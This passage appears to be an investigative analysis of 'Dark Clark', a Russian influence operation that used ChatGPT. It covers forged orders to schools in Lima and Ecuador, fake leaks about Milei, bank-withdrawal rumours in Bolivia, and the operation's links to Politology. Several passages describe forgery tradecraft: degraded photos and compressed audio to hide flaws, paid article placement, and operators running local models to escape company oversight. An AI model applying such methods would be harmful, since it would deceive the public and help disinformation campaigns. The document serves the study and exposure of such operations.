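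Anthropic has many such cases, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published a month before the Dark Clark report, devotes about forty pages to influence operations. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. If the firms exchange names, email addresses and payment details, an operator banned by one will find it harder to start again with another.

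Russian operators may already pay for more than one service. In July 2026, INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project published invoices showing that Politology had bought subscriptions to both ChatGPT and Claude, as Lautman recounts. The invoices led investigators to a man who coordinated the network's work in the Central African Republic. The investigators did not connect those accounts with Dark Clark, so the invoices are not firm evidence about its operators. They do show that a Russian influence network could treat chatbots as an ordinary office expense, and losing one subscription would hardly disrupt its work.

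OpenAI had no power over the SRC's staff or website, but a hosting company can remove a site, and investigators with a court order can ask who paid for it. Passing on the information may therefore matter more than closing the accounts, though no public result has followed so far.

When OpenAI banned the accounts, its investigators also lost the ability to read the operators' own descriptions of their work. The Chinese operation in the February report already used AI models running on its own computers. Operators who do this have no account for a company to close, and they can write their reports without a company reading them.

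## Forged instructions to schools in Peru and Ecuador

The forged instruction to schools in Lima left the longest public trail of any incident in Dark Clark. It started with an email in May 2026, and by the summer a Polish member of the European Parliament was reacting to the result. The only evidence for some of the steps in between is what the operators told their superior. The press reported others before anyone had publicly mentioned a Russian role.

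### The email to schools in Lima

The operators said they had impersonated an education authority, presumably the Dirección Regional de Educación de Lima Metropolitana, which ranks between the education ministry and the local offices that supervise schools. Neither NPR nor Lautman quotes the email.

According to BlackSeaNews, the operators asked for 10- to 15-minute events in honour of three Ukrainian political figures, as part of an invented "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". It dates the instruction to 21 May, but that may have been the date set for the events. The United Nations' World Day for Cultural Diversity falls on 21 May, and Peruvian institutions have marked a day of cultural and linguistic diversity on the same date. If the events were set for that day, the operators added the Ukrainian figures to an existing observance rather than inventing one.

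The only evidence that the operators sent the email is their own claim. Peru's education ministry reportedly warned about a forged instruction later, which is some outside support that one existed.

### The school in San Borja

On 26 June the Lima daily La Razón published *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), about an event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school in the district of San Borja. The school displayed portraits of Stepan Bandera, Symon Petliura and President Volodymyr Zelensky, and teachers explained to pupils what each man had contributed to Ukrainian history. These are presumably the three figures in BlackSeaNews' account.

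La Razón reported that the school held the event with the support of Ukraine's embassy, and did not mention an email or an order from an education office. Its evidence of the embassy's support came from social media. One X user wrote that the embassy had promoted the activity. Another, whom the paper described as a Ukrainian citizen, said she had heard of it from a friend who worked at the school, and congratulated the teachers. The paper quoted nobody from the embassy, the school or the education authorities, and gave no date for the event.

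The embassy's role in the story is odd, because a school that believed it was following an order from the education directorate would presumably name the directorate if asked. The forged email may have mentioned the embassy as a partner, or the X users may have assumed it was involved. The operators may also have written the posts themselves to shift responsibility from a Peruvian office to a Ukrainian one. No one has published evidence that the accounts were fake, though, and both could belong to real people repeating what they had heard.

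The file name of the photograph with the article suggests that somebody saved it from WhatsApp on 25 June, the day before publication. The newsroom probably shares pictures this way, since the paper's own front page a few days later has the same kind of file name. The photograph's file name is therefore little evidence that someone supplied the story.

La Razón also reported a detail that is harder to explain as routine. Citing posts by unnamed "organisers", it wrote that the embassy had provided teaching materials questioning whether Ukrainian insurgents were responsible for the "Volhynia massacre". Few people in Lima will have heard of Volhynia, but in Poland it is the main grievance against Bandera's movement, so whoever spread the claim may already have had Polish readers in mind. The materials may never have existed, as the other accounts of the case do not mention them.

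The Peruvian outlet Extra and La Razón each described only one event, quite possibly the same one, while the operators claimed that several schools had obeyed. Their claim is plausible, since other schools could have held a ten-minute event without any newspaper reporting it, but nobody outside the operation has confirmed it.

Extra presented the event as a controversy, while La Razón was friendly and wrote of bonds between the Peruvian and Ukrainian peoples. The friendly article was arguably more useful to Russia, because its praise for the embassy looked like proof that Ukraine was proud of promoting Bandera. A hostile article would have made some readers wonder who was behind it.

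### Why Bandera divides Poles and Ukrainians

Bandera was born in 1909 in Galicia, a region that belonged to Poland between the world wars and now lies partly in western Ukraine. He joined the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists, which used assassination in its fight for an independent state. A Polish court sentenced him to death for his part in the 1934 murder of the interior minister, Bronisław Pieracki, but the authorities commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. He left prison when Germany invaded Poland in 1939, and soon led the more radical wing of the organization.

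In June 1941, as German troops drove the Soviet army out of Lviv, Bandera's followers proclaimed a Ukrainian state there and promised to cooperate with Germany. The Germans did not want such a state, and they arrested Bandera and held him until the autumn of 1944, for much of that time in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. A KGB agent killed him in Munich in 1959.

Polish anger at Bandera is mostly about killings that took place while he was a prisoner of the Germans. In 1943 the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, which his wing of the organization controlled, began to kill Polish civilians in Volhynia and then in eastern Galicia. Historians usually put the number of Polish dead between 50,000 and 100,000. Polish units killed thousands of Ukrainians in reprisals. Historians disagree about Bandera's personal responsibility because he was imprisoned at the time, but the killers were fighting in his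 name, and Poles still call them *banderowcy*, Bandera's people.

In 2016, Poland's parliament described the killings as genocide, a term Ukraine does not accept. Many Ukrainians think of Bandera mainly as an enemy of Moscow, and his popularity rose after the 2022 invasion. Poland and Ukraine can be close allies against Russia and still quarrel over him, so anyone who wants to divide them can exploit the dispute.

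Petliura is a less obvious choice. He led the Ukrainian People's Republic in the wars that followed the Russian Revolution, when soldiers nominally under his command murdered many thousands of Jews. But he was also Poland's ally against the Bolsheviks in 1920, so his portrait would have annoyed Poles less than Bandera's. The three portraits were more useful to a Russian propagandist as a set, because hanging Zelensky beside the other two implied to pupils or readers that he was their heir.

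Ukraine has streets named after both Bandera and Petliura, so it was believable that its embassy would honour them, though doing so would have been tactless. Neither name was likely to alarm a teacher in Lima, where *bandera* is the ordinary word for a flag.

### From Lima to the European Parliament

On 2 July, six days after the article in La Razón, the Polish periodical Myśl Polska published a piece by Mateusz Piskorski with a title that means roughly "Zelensky as Bandera's successor". Polish authorities arrested Piskorski, a former member of Poland's parliament, in 2016 on suspicion of spying for Russia, which he denied. According to Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026), an analysis by the Polish foundation Info Ops Polska, Piskorski used Peruvian press reports to describe the event at Romeo Luna Victoria and accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting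 a nationalist version of their country's history.

The title and argument of the Myśl Polska story about Bandera portraits in a school are closer to a polemic, though some accounts call it a news report. *Engelgard, Raźny, Piskorski* (2025), from the Ukrainian outlet Espreso, had called Myśl Polska a consistent channel for anti-Ukrainian and pro-Russian messages and named Piskorski as one of their most prolific authors in Poland. Espreso is hardly neutral on the subject, but a magazine with such a record would not have needed persuading to print the story.

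No one has confirmed the operators' claim that they placed the article. Piskorski may have received a tip, since someone in Warsaw would be unlikely to come across school news from a Lima daily within a week. He may also have seen the story on one of the many Russian or Spanish-language channels that collect material embarrassing to Ukraine. Disinfo Digest called the affair a Russian provocation, but Piskorski could have written his article believing that the embassy had organised the event, since no official in Peru had yet publicly said otherwise.

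NPR does not name the Polish member of the European Parliament who responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. It was probably Grzegorz Braun, since the title of Disinfo Digest's analysis pairs Piskorski with someone called Braun. Grzegorz Braun has been a far-right member of that parliament since 2024 and has persistently criticized Polish support for Ukraine. The reaction is the operation's best-documented effect, because it was public and OpenAI could check it. It was also the main reason for the operation's high rating.

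The proposal fit Polish politics at the time. In August 2025 President Karol Nawrocki had called for the law to treat the symbols of Bandera's movement like Nazi ones. The same year Poland made 11 July, the anniversary of the worst day of killing in Volhynia, a national day of remembrance. Piskorski's article came out nine days before the anniversary. Polish politicians on the far right would probably have attacked Bandera's admirers that month even without the story about a school in Lima. The operators gave them a new example and a new accusation, that Ukraine was exporting the cult of Bandera to children on another continent.

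Russian propagandists had tried a similar forgery four years earlier. *Russia-aligned hacktivists stir up anti-Ukrainian sentiments in Poland* (2022), a study by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, describes a letter that the pro-Kremlin Telegram channel Joker DPR published on 16 August 2022. The letter, supposedly from Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked the Polish authorities to rename the Russian embassy's street in Warsaw after Bandera.

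The 2022 forgers made their letter public, so it worked only on people who thought it was genuine, and Kuleba could deny having written it. The letter to the Lima schools had to convince only a few head teachers, and once it did, a real event took place with real portraits. A Polish reader did not need to trust any document, and an embassy that denied involvement would have to explain the photographs.

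### The warning in Peru

According to BlackSeaNews, the education ministry issued its warning following an inquiry from the embassy, about two months after the instruction. That would be in the second half of July, some weeks after the articles in Lima and Warsaw. BlackSeaNews quotes neither the embassy nor the ministry, and NPR and Lautman do not mention the warning. The sequence is still believable, because the embassy knew it had not organised the event and the press had just credited it with doing so.

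By then a correction in Lima could do little to counter the Polish version, because people who had seen Piskorski's article in early July had no particular reason to follow announcements from Peru's education ministry. NPR linked to the articles by Extra and Myśl Polska in October and mentioned no correction by either.

La Razón reported on an embassy and a cultural event but did not mention an email from the education directorate. If the operators described the fake address before the ministry issued its warning, they knew something that was not in the article, which could help to show that they were telling the truth. A later description would be weaker evidence, because anybody could have copied the detail from the warning.

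OpenAI has the dates of the reports, but the press accounts do not give them. The operators mentioned the Polish coverage, so they must have finished at least that part after 2 July. Their description of the email would be strong evidence that they or their colleagues had sent it if they wrote it in the next two or three weeks, but much weaker evidence if they wrote it in August, given their habit of claiming other people's work. The timing also matters for the photographs, since a newspaper had already published one of them by the end of June.

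### The oath in Ecuador

The Ecuadorian forgery, which instructed schools to swear loyalty to President Noboa and to Erik Prince of Blackwater, used the same method for a different purpose. According to BlackSeaNews, some schools complied, there was a scandal in regional media, and the education minister, Gilda Alcívar, condemned the manipulation, reportedly on 16 June 2026.

Every year, final-year students in Ecuador swear allegiance to the national flag at a school ceremony with uniforms, speeches and parents in attendance, so a head teacher told to organise an oath would have known what to do. But the forged instructions called for an oath of loyalty to a serving politician, which is close to the opposite of what the flag ceremony stands for.

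Prince's name would have made it worse. He founded Blackwater, which became notorious in 2007 when its guards shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in a Baghdad square. In March 2025 Noboa announced an alliance with Prince against organised crime, and the following month Prince appeared alongside Ecuadorian security forces during an operation in Guayaquil. Noboa's critics saw this as handing part of the country's security to a foreign mercenary. In November 2025 Ecuadorians voted against allowing foreign military bases, a defeat for the president. Children swearing loyalty to both men would have confirmed the worst beliefs of Noboa's opponents about him, and a local audience would have needed no explanation.

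The evidence for the Ecuadorian case is thinner than for the Peruvian one. Lautman lists Ecuador among the targets and writes in general terms that the operators tricked schools, but her detailed example is from Peru, and NPR does not discuss the oath. The BlackSeaNews account does not give the number of schools or explain how the forgery was discovered. It attributes the forgery to the operation without distinguishing what the operators claimed from what OpenAI established.

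The scandal was public by the middle of June, so an operator looking for something to report could have found it in the Ecuadorian press. The resemblance between the two forgeries is some evidence that the same people were responsible for both. In each, a false education office ordered a short ceremony that would embarrass someone Moscow wanted to embarrass. But the resemblance could also have led the operators to claim someone else's forgery, perhaps that of a domestic opponent of Noboa.

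### Why the schools obeyed

The forged order to Peruvian schools required only a 15-minute event. A head teacher who doubted it would have had to ring an office and wait for an answer, which was more trouble than holding the event. Neither forgery included a request for money, passwords or private data, which people learn to look for in a suspicious email.

Ministries in both countries also regularly tell schools to hold commemorations, join campaigns and send proof that they took part. Many of these instructions seem pointless to the people who carry them out, so head teachers have little practice in refusing an order because it is strange. Schools normally send photographs back to the office to show that they have done the work. If the operators' account is true, this habit gave them their evidence without any further deception.

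The Peruvian forgery worked because school staff knew too little about Ukrainian history to object, and they could not be expected to know more. Ecuadorian teachers knew who Noboa was, and many would have known of Prince, so ignorance cannot explain why they obeyed. Some may have thought the order ridiculous but hesitated to question a tribute to the president, especially since their jobs depended on the state. This is a guess, as no teacher from either country appears in the published accounts.

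### How the frauds came to light

The same difference probably explains how long each deception lasted. Anyone who watched an Ecuadorian child swear loyalty to Noboa could see that something was wrong, and regional media had a story immediately. In San Borja, pupils and parents saw portraits of three foreigners at an event about cultural diversity. The Ukrainian embassy, which had the best reason to object, was not present.

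If the reported dates are right, Alcívar's denunciation came ten days before La Razón published its article and about a month before the Peruvian ministry's warning. A journalist in Lima who had followed the Ecuadorian scandal might have asked the San Borja school who had ordered the event. But the Ecuadorian story looked like an insult to the country's president, while the Peruvian one looked like a friendly gesture by a foreign embassy, and there is no sign that officials in either country connected them before October.

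Peru's denial was also more credible than Ecuador's. Peru's education ministry had no stake in Bandera's reputation, and it was correcting a false order sent in the name of its own regional office. Alcívar, however, belonged to the government that the oath made look ridiculous. Ecuadorians who already thought Noboa wanted a cult of personality could easily assume the ministry had given the order and then backed down.

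A phone call to the real office would have stopped either forgery. Once the claims were published, they were harder to check. A reporter in Lima could have called the embassy or asked to see the school's instructions, but a Polish reader had only an article that cited other articles.

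## Forged leaks and false stories about Argentina, Bolivia and Ukraine

The operators' false stories only needed people to pass them on, whereas the letters to schools worked only if head teachers obeyed them. Known examples include a story about the Argentine president's dogs, a rumour about Bolivian banks and the supposed sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine. A related forgery attributed an accusation against Ecuador's president to a television network. For most of these, the main evidence that the operators were involved is that they took credit.

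### How a forged leak travels

A forged leak starts as written text, and ChatGPT drafted that text in some of Dark Clark's cases. A forger can then add a letterhead, a stamp and a signature, and photograph the page badly so that nobody can examine these details closely. Background noise can hide flaws in a forged recording, and messaging apps compress audio files, which removes some of the traces a specialist would look for.

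Calling a forged document a leak also gives readers a reason to overlook signs that it is fake. They do not expect to find a leaked document on a ministry's website or to learn who supplied it, and they expect the official concerned to deny it.

The forger next needs somewhere to publish that does not lead back to Russia, such as a new social media account or an obscure website. In a well-documented case from autumn 2023, a young woman said in a video that she had worked at Cartier in New York and that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there. She showed a supposed receipt. A Nigerian newspaper's website ran the story, so pro-Russian accounts could cite a newspaper instead of an unknown woman. Fact-checkers pointed out that Zelenska was in Canada on the date of the receipt.

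Some operators pay to get a story into the press. *Leak reveals Russian campaign to discredit Milei through Argentine media outlets* (MercoPress, 2026) covers leaked files on Politology's work in Argentina, which list more than 250 articles on at least 23 news sites between June and October 2024. The network's books show payments of $350 to $3,100 per article and at least $283,100 in all. Álvarez Jurado, Cariboni and colleagues (2026), who worked on the leak for Forbidden Stories and its partners, found that at least four of the bylines were fake. All 15 outlets that the journalists interviewed denied taking money from Russian agents.

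Those denials may be honest. Two people told the investigators they had taken money, but from intermediaries who claimed to represent Argentine businesspeople opposed to the government. They received less than the files recorded, and Odessa Journal suggests someone inside the network may have kept the difference. It also reports that editors admitted publishing articles without properly checking who had written them. An editor could therefore help a Russian operation without knowing it, as the SRC's researchers apparently did.

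One planted story said that Milei had sent saboteurs to attack a gas pipeline in Chile. In Odessa Journal's version, Chile had arrested them. An editor could have checked the story with the Chilean police, but one who trusted the intermediary and had already accepted payment had little reason to do so.

Officials who learn of a forgery can deny it, which spreads the claim to people who had missed it, or stay silent, which can look like an admission. Officials faced this choice with at least a few of Dark Clark's claims, since Antoniuk mentions denials as well as fact-checks.

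### Cartier collars for the president's dogs

The Argentine story was that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Milei's mastiffs are famous in Argentina. Several are clones of an earlier dog, and he named them after economists he admires. He is also famous for austerity, and Álvarez Jurado and colleagues recall that he brought in budget cuts and layoffs in his first year in office. The story used these well-known facts to make him look like a hypocrite.

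The collar story did not accuse Milei of a crime, since a president may spend his own money on his dogs. This makes it harder to disprove than a charge of theft, which could be checked against public accounts. Milei cannot prove that he did not buy the collar, and jewellers rarely discuss their customers. The false story about Zelenska included a date that fact-checkers could investigate. It is unclear whether the collar story came with any document.

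Both stories describe extravagant spending at Cartier in the household of a leader who was at odds with Moscow and was asking the public for sacrifices. This close resemblance is weak evidence of a common author, because Cartier is an obvious choice for anyone inventing an extravagant purchase.

Lautman calls the story fabricated but does not date it, name the outlet that first published it, or mention any denial. She says the operators claimed credit for it after others had connected it with Politology. Published accounts do not show whether the operators invented the story or borrowed it.

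If the story was part of the 2024 campaign, it was published while Milei was cutting spending hardest and supporting Ukraine most openly. If it was published later, he had already moved away from Kyiv, and Moscow would have had less reason to attack him.

### Graffiti in Buenos Aires

The operators also took credit for graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. Unlike a forged document, graffiti misleads people only about who made it, because passers-by assume an angry Argentine painted it. The words may be an ordinary insult that many residents agree with and that fact-checkers cannot refute.

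It is also very easy to claim credit falsely for graffiti. Political crews have painted walls in Buenos Aires for decades, and many people have been willing to insult Milei without pay during his presidency. An operator in Russia needs only a photograph from social media.

According to Odessa Journal, Politology's agents had earlier secretly commissioned graffiti in Buenos Aires and hung banners at football matches. That graffiti attacked Ukraine, while the graffiti that Dark Clark's operators claimed attacked Milei. The earlier work shows that a Russian network could find people in the city to paint for it, which makes the later claim more believable but does not prove that the same people painted both.

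Investigators in France had better evidence in a similar case. In October 2023, stencilled Stars of David appeared on buildings in and around Paris, and officials found that automated accounts from a Russian network had posted photographs of them well before ordinary users did. Someone had evidently told the network where to look. No comparable evidence, such as early photographs or a message or payment to the painters, has been published about the graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires.

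### Argentine reactions

Argentina's government had been talking about Russian interference for more than a year before OpenAI's report. In June 2025 the presidential spokesman, Manuel Adorni, announced that the State Intelligence Secretariat (SIDE) had detected a group of Russian residents working for Moscow (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina’s spies expose alleged Russian disinformation group*, 2025). He called the group La Compañía, another name for Politology.

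Two months later, Argentine media published recordings in which a voice attributed to Diego Spagnuolo, then head of the national disability agency, described bribes that supposedly involved the president's sister, Karina Milei. The government denied wrongdoing. After recordings of Karina Milei also came out, the government alleged an illegal intelligence operation and suggested Russian and Venezuelan connections. Nobody has tied the recordings to Dark Clark, but the affair shows that a leaked recording can get a lot of attention in Argentina and that a government there can be quick to blame foreigners.

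After journalists published the leaked files in April 2026, Milei spoke of "institutional gravity rarely seen in history" and promised to identify everyone involved, according to MercoPress. Russia's embassy in Buenos Aires dismissed the investigation as anti-Russian, and the foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, answered that the matter was before the courts. SIDE said it had referred the case to the judiciary in October 2025. openDemocracy's *Russia tried to discredit Milei in Argentina* disputes this, saying there is no trace of any such referral.

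If a court has had a file on the network since 2025, the file may contain messages or records of payments that would show who was responsible for the collar story and the graffiti. If SIDE never made the referral, Argentine prosecutors may have started investigating only after the press did.

Neither Argentina's nor Bolivia's government appears to have responded publicly to OpenAI's report of 8 October. Spanish-language media did cover the report. In the Dominican Republic, Acento published *OpenAI detecta red de periodistas falsos*, whose headline refers to fake journalists from the Iranian operation, but whose summary mentions Argentina and Bolivia as targets of attempts to influence political debate.

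Milei returned to the subject of foreign manipulation that autumn. Guareschi (2026), in *Milei cree que contrataron cuentas de X del exterior para "bardearlo"*, reported on 17 November that the president had amplified his online supporters' accusation that somebody had hired accounts abroad to insult him on X. His adviser Santiago Caputo spoke of a coordinated campaign with help from local politicians. Nobody has reported that Dark Clark hired such accounts, so the accusation is not obviously a reaction to OpenAI's findings.

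A president under attack has a motive to say that his critics work for foreigners, and real Russian operations make the charge more believable even when it is wrong. Most Argentines who mock Milei's dogs or paint slogans against him have no connection with Russia.

### The rumour about Bolivian banks

In Bolivia, the operators claimed responsibility for rumours of limits on cash withdrawals from banks. Only BlackSeaNews mentions the rumours, in a single clause that gives no date and names no bank. It is not clear where they first appeared or whether they spread through a forged decree, a recording or forwarded messages.

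Bolivians had good reason to take such a rumour seriously. From 2023 the country ran short of dollars, and banks restricted how many customers could withdraw. In April 2023 the authorities took over Banco Fassil, one of the largest banks, after depositors had queued for weeks to get their money. Many Bolivians also know about the *corralito*, the limit on withdrawals that Argentina imposed in December 2001, which helped bring down its government.

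A rumour of withdrawal limits can do damage that a story about dog collars cannot, because people acting on it can make it true. Banks lend out most of their deposits and keep only a small part in cash. A depositor who hears the rumour has good reason to withdraw her money at once, even if she doubts it, because she loses little by withdrawing and may lose a lot by waiting. If enough depositors do this, even a sound bank runs out of cash and has to limit withdrawals.

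In June 2014, anonymous messages in Bulgaria warned that banks were about to fail, a week after one large bank had run into trouble. Customers of another bank withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) in a few hours, and the state had to support the banks with emergency credit. No report describes anything similar in Bolivia as a result of the rumours the operators claimed to have spread.

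A central bank can answer rumours of a deposit freeze by publishing figures on reserves or keeping branches open late. A flat denial is often less effective, because governments that intend to freeze deposits deny it until the last moment. BlackSeaNews names no official or fact-checker who rebutted the Bolivian rumours. Antoniuk's general statement about denials may cover them, but Antoniuk does not specify which stories drew a response.

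The operators' claim is also doubtful, because people in a country with a banking crisis in recent memory will start such rumours without Russian help. If the operators did ask ChatGPT for incidents to claim, a bank rumour would have been ideal, since it has no known author who might contradict them.

The rumour's date also matters because a panic over deposits would have hurt whichever Bolivian president was in office. Luis Arce, a left-winger on good terms with Moscow, was president until November 2025. His successor, Rodrigo Paz, won that year's election after nearly two decades dominated by Arce's party and has repaired relations with Washington. The school forgeries date from 2026, which makes Paz the likelier target, but the operators may also have claimed credit for older events.

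### The Brazilian influencer

BlackSeaNews also reports that the operators took credit for a made-up story that a Brazilian influencer had been sold to Ukraine. It does not name the influencer or explain what the "sale" meant, though it was presumably human trafficking. It also doesn't mention any outlet that carried the story or anyone who denied it.

An influencer is a useful victim for a forger because followers will share alarming news about them, and Brazilians with no interest in the war may still care about someone they watch every day. But a living influencer can quickly disprove the story by posting a video from home. The forgers could have avoided this by inventing the person or choosing one who had stopped posting.

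Pro-Russian outlets had repeatedly accused Ukrainians of trafficking before, claiming without credible evidence that they sold children or harvested organs. This story set the alleged crime in Brazil, which gave it a local victim, much as the school event in Lima gave the Bandera story a local setting.

This is the only case in the published accounts that involves Brazil. Its purpose is easier to judge than that of the Argentine and Bolivian stories, because it has no evident connection with Brazilian parties or elections and could only have made Ukraine look bad. It is uncertain whether the operators wrote it, since BlackSeaNews lists it, like the bank rumours, only among the things for which they claimed responsibility.

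### The false accusation from Teleamazonas

The forgery made it appear that Teleamazonas, one of Ecuador's main television networks, had accused President Daniel Noboa of recruiting mercenaries for Ukraine. The network had made no such accusation. The Ecuadorian fact-checking outlet Lupa addressed the claim in an article titled "¿Teleamazonas acusó a Noboa de reclutar mercenarios para Ucrania?" ("Did Teleamazonas accuse Noboa of recruiting mercenaries for Ukraine?").

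The claim covers both what Teleamazonas reported and what President Noboa did. A fact-checker can quickly settle the first part by asking the newsroom or looking through its broadcasts, but showing that Noboa is not secretly recruiting anyone is much harder. A reader who learns that the report is fake may still believe the accusation.

By using the network's name, the forgers also did not have to persuade a newsroom to publish, which had cost Politology so much money in Argentina. Their story looked as though an editor had already checked it. But the real newsroom is easy to contact and has good reason to object.

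Ecuadorians had been arguing about mercenaries since at least March 2025, when Luisa González, Noboa's rival in the presidential election, condemned his plan to bring in Blackwater, according to Diaz's *Luisa González rechaza plan de Noboa de contratar mercenarios* (2025). The subject returned in June 2026, when Noboa declared a new internal armed conflict and Interior Minister John Reimberg explained how foreign armed forces would operate in the country, according to Teleamazonas' *Reimberg anuncia cómo operarán las fuerzas armadas extranjeras en Ecuador* (2026). That was two days after the education minister reportedly condemned the forged oath to Noboa and Erik Prince.

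The real argument was about armed foreigners coming to Ecuador. The forgery made it look as if the president was sending Ecuadorians to fight in another country's war, a more frightening idea for families with sons of military age.

Ecuadorians have gone to the war, and some of their families blame Russia. Teleamazonas' *Familias de ecuatorianos reclutados para la guerra entre Rusia y Ucrania* (2026) describes how relatives of recruits took their case to the Russian embassy in Quito in November 2026, demanding to know where the recruits were and complaining of deceptive job offers. The forgery, by contrast, used Teleamazonas' name to accuse Noboa and Ukraine. The genuine report came after OpenAI's, so the forgers were not responding to it, but Russian recruitment of foreigners had been in the news for years. Accusing Ukraine of the same practice would have made such news less damaging to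 Moscow.

Antoniuk, Lautman and BlackSeaNews do not mention the Teleamazonas forgery. It fits Dark Clark well, since it attacked Noboa and Ukraine together and led to a fact-check. But others had the same motives, so its theme alone does not show that the operators made it.

### Party, foreign policy or distrust

The best-supported motive in Argentina is foreign policy. openDemocracy's *Fake authors, fake stories* links the 2024 campaign to Milei's support for Ukraine and his efforts to please the Biden administration. He had invited President Volodymyr Zelensky to his inauguration and received him in the presidential palace. MercoPress says that Argentina moved away from Ukraine after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that the campaign then lost its purpose. Russia would have gained if Milei had become unpopular for spending money on his dogs, even if no one mentioned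 the war.

According to MercoPress, the campaign also sought to support Argentina's opposition and divide the ruling coalition. The Argentine newspaper El Litoral writes that the documents point to attempts to influence opinion polls and political processes with the legislative elections in mind. This helped whoever opposed Milei, but it does not show that the Russians preferred a particular party. As described, neither the collar story nor the graffiti promoted an alternative to him.

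Much of the 2024 work drew attention to bad news, and the Buenos Aires Times' *Investigation reveals Milei was targeted by Russia disinformation campaign* (2026) describes a system for doing this as well as for planting fakes. Such material could spread distrust even if it changed no votes. In its later article, openDemocracy argues that the campaign damaged Argentina's media because readers learned that dozens of sites had carried Russian fictions. However, that damage resulted from the campaign's exposure, which the Russians had probably hoped to avoid.

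These motives explain the 2024 campaign better than they explain Dark Clark. Dark Clark's operators may have had the same motives, or they may have chosen well-known stories against Milei because a superior would recognise them.

The purpose of the Bolivian rumour is harder to judge. MercoPress reports that Politology worked to strengthen Arce in 2024, so spreading panic about banks during his presidency would have undermined that work. Under Paz, the same rumour would have weakened a government friendly to Washington and might have helped the left. The aim could also have been only to make Bolivians trust their institutions less, whoever was in power. Without a date or the original message, none of these explanations is better supported than the others. If the operators merely found the rumour and took credit for it, its author may have had no political purpose.

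## The evidence on who ran the operation

OpenAI placed the operators of Dark Clark in Russia. It also found signs of a connection with the Politology network but did not conclude that the network was responsible. The claim that a Russian state agency directed the work rests mainly on what journalists have learned about Politology.

### Signs of Russian origin

Antoniuk reports that the operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs. Neither detail proves much alone, because tens of millions of people outside Russia speak Russian and a VPN user may be almost anywhere.

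OpenAI probably had other evidence. It said the operators used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. That explanation assumes they were in Russia, so OpenAI must have worked out their location in some other way. Press accounts do not say how. A company that runs an online service can often see the time zone of a user's browser, the phone number or payment card behind an account, and when the account is used. VPN connections also drop sometimes, which can briefly expose the user's real IP address.

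OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Russia with certainty. According to Antoniuk, the operators "appeared" to be based in Russia. In August, OpenAI used the words "very likely" about the origin of the accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute.

The Russian origin is the best-supported part of the attribution, even though outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Someone could in theory have framed Russia. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted false clues in their software that pointed to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. But framing Russia through ChatGPT would have been very roundabout, because the impostors would have had to employ researchers, write private reports to an invented boss and hope that OpenAI noticed.

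The evidence doesn't show who employed the operators, because people in Russia can run influence campaigns for private clients. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Iranian case, OpenAI said the activity looked consistent with a commercial actor working for hire, but could not identify that actor either.

### Politology after Prigozhin

In January 2023, the United States sanctioned Africa Politology, which it described as a propaganda group acting for Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin died that August. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, February 2026) reported that the wider network had survived him and was still growing. At least 17 of the 60 or so agents it named had already worked for Prigozhin, the most senior of them since 2013 or 2014.

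The journalists relied mostly on 76 leaked internal documents in Russian, totalling 1,431 pages, which an anonymous sender had given to the editor of The Continent, a pan-African news outlet. According to *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026), they authenticated the files by checking them against open sources and earlier investigations, and with help from European security sources. Much of the material is too mundane for a forger to have bothered inventing, such as taxi rides to the St Petersburg office and an order for 245 carnations on the first anniversary of Prigozhin's death.

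By May 2024 Politology had 98 agents. It spent more than $7.3 million between January and September of that year, and nearly all of its monthly budget arrived in cash.

The network began working in Bolivia in July 2024, when it sent seven specialists to La Paz to help President Luis Arce. Many Bolivians suspected Arce of staging a coup attempt against himself three weeks earlier. The Russians set up an "anti-crisis headquarters" and then a working group inside the communication ministry. They commissioned opinion polls, fed favourable language to the press and planned smears against Arce's rival Evo Morales. They also decided to open an office for 15 to 20 people, including possible local recruits, and bought 40 phones and 80 SIM cards. The effort failed, Arce has been in prison on corruption charges since December 2025, and Politology has moved the seven agents elsewhere, according to Layan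 and colleagues.

Argentina's government made its accusation in June 2025, eight months before journalists published anything from the leak. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Argentinian intelligence uncovers Russian influence and disinformation network* (2025) reports that officials accused five Russian residents, led by Lev Andriashvili and his wife, Irina Yakovenko, of trying to recruit people loyal to Russia for campaigns against the Argentine state. Officials tied the group to Prigozhin's old "troll factory". According to the Buenos Aires Times, the government also said the couple's organisation had influenced civil society groups and spied for Moscow.

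The Argentine accusation and the leaked files may not be independent sources on Politology. *Breached* (2026), by INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner (AEOW), describes a second leak of hundreds of newer documents. In one of them, a memo of 24 March 2026, Politology's security team wrote that it believed somebody had passed the stolen information to third parties before the press got it, and that this had led to the accusations in Argentina, Angola and the Dominican Republic. If so, Argentine intelligence and the journalists may have drawn on the same files. But the team could have been wrong, since a security team looking for the cause of several failures might well blame them all on one breach.

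Angola has taken its case furthest. It arrested two men associated with Politology in August 2025, and a court convicted them in July 2026. The Dominican Republic detained another Russian, Dmitrii Novikov, in September 2025 and alleged that he had run disinformation and spying operations in Argentina. These cases support the claim that Politology operates abroad and has worked on Latin America, but they began before the school forgeries, and INPACT/AEOW do not link them to Dark Clark.

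### What connects the operators with Politology

According to Lautman, OpenAI has two kinds of evidence for a connection between the operation and Politology. The operators claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including the story about President Milei's Cartier dog collars and the graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations.

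The collar story seems to have been Politology's work. Euromaidan Press' *A 26-year-old Russian flew into Argentina to break Milei* lists it among the articles the network planted in 2024 and gives the supposed price of the collars as $64,000. Anyone who truthfully claimed the story had probably worked for Politology or alongside it. But Dark Clark's operators took credit for other people's work so often that their claim to this story is weak evidence on its own.

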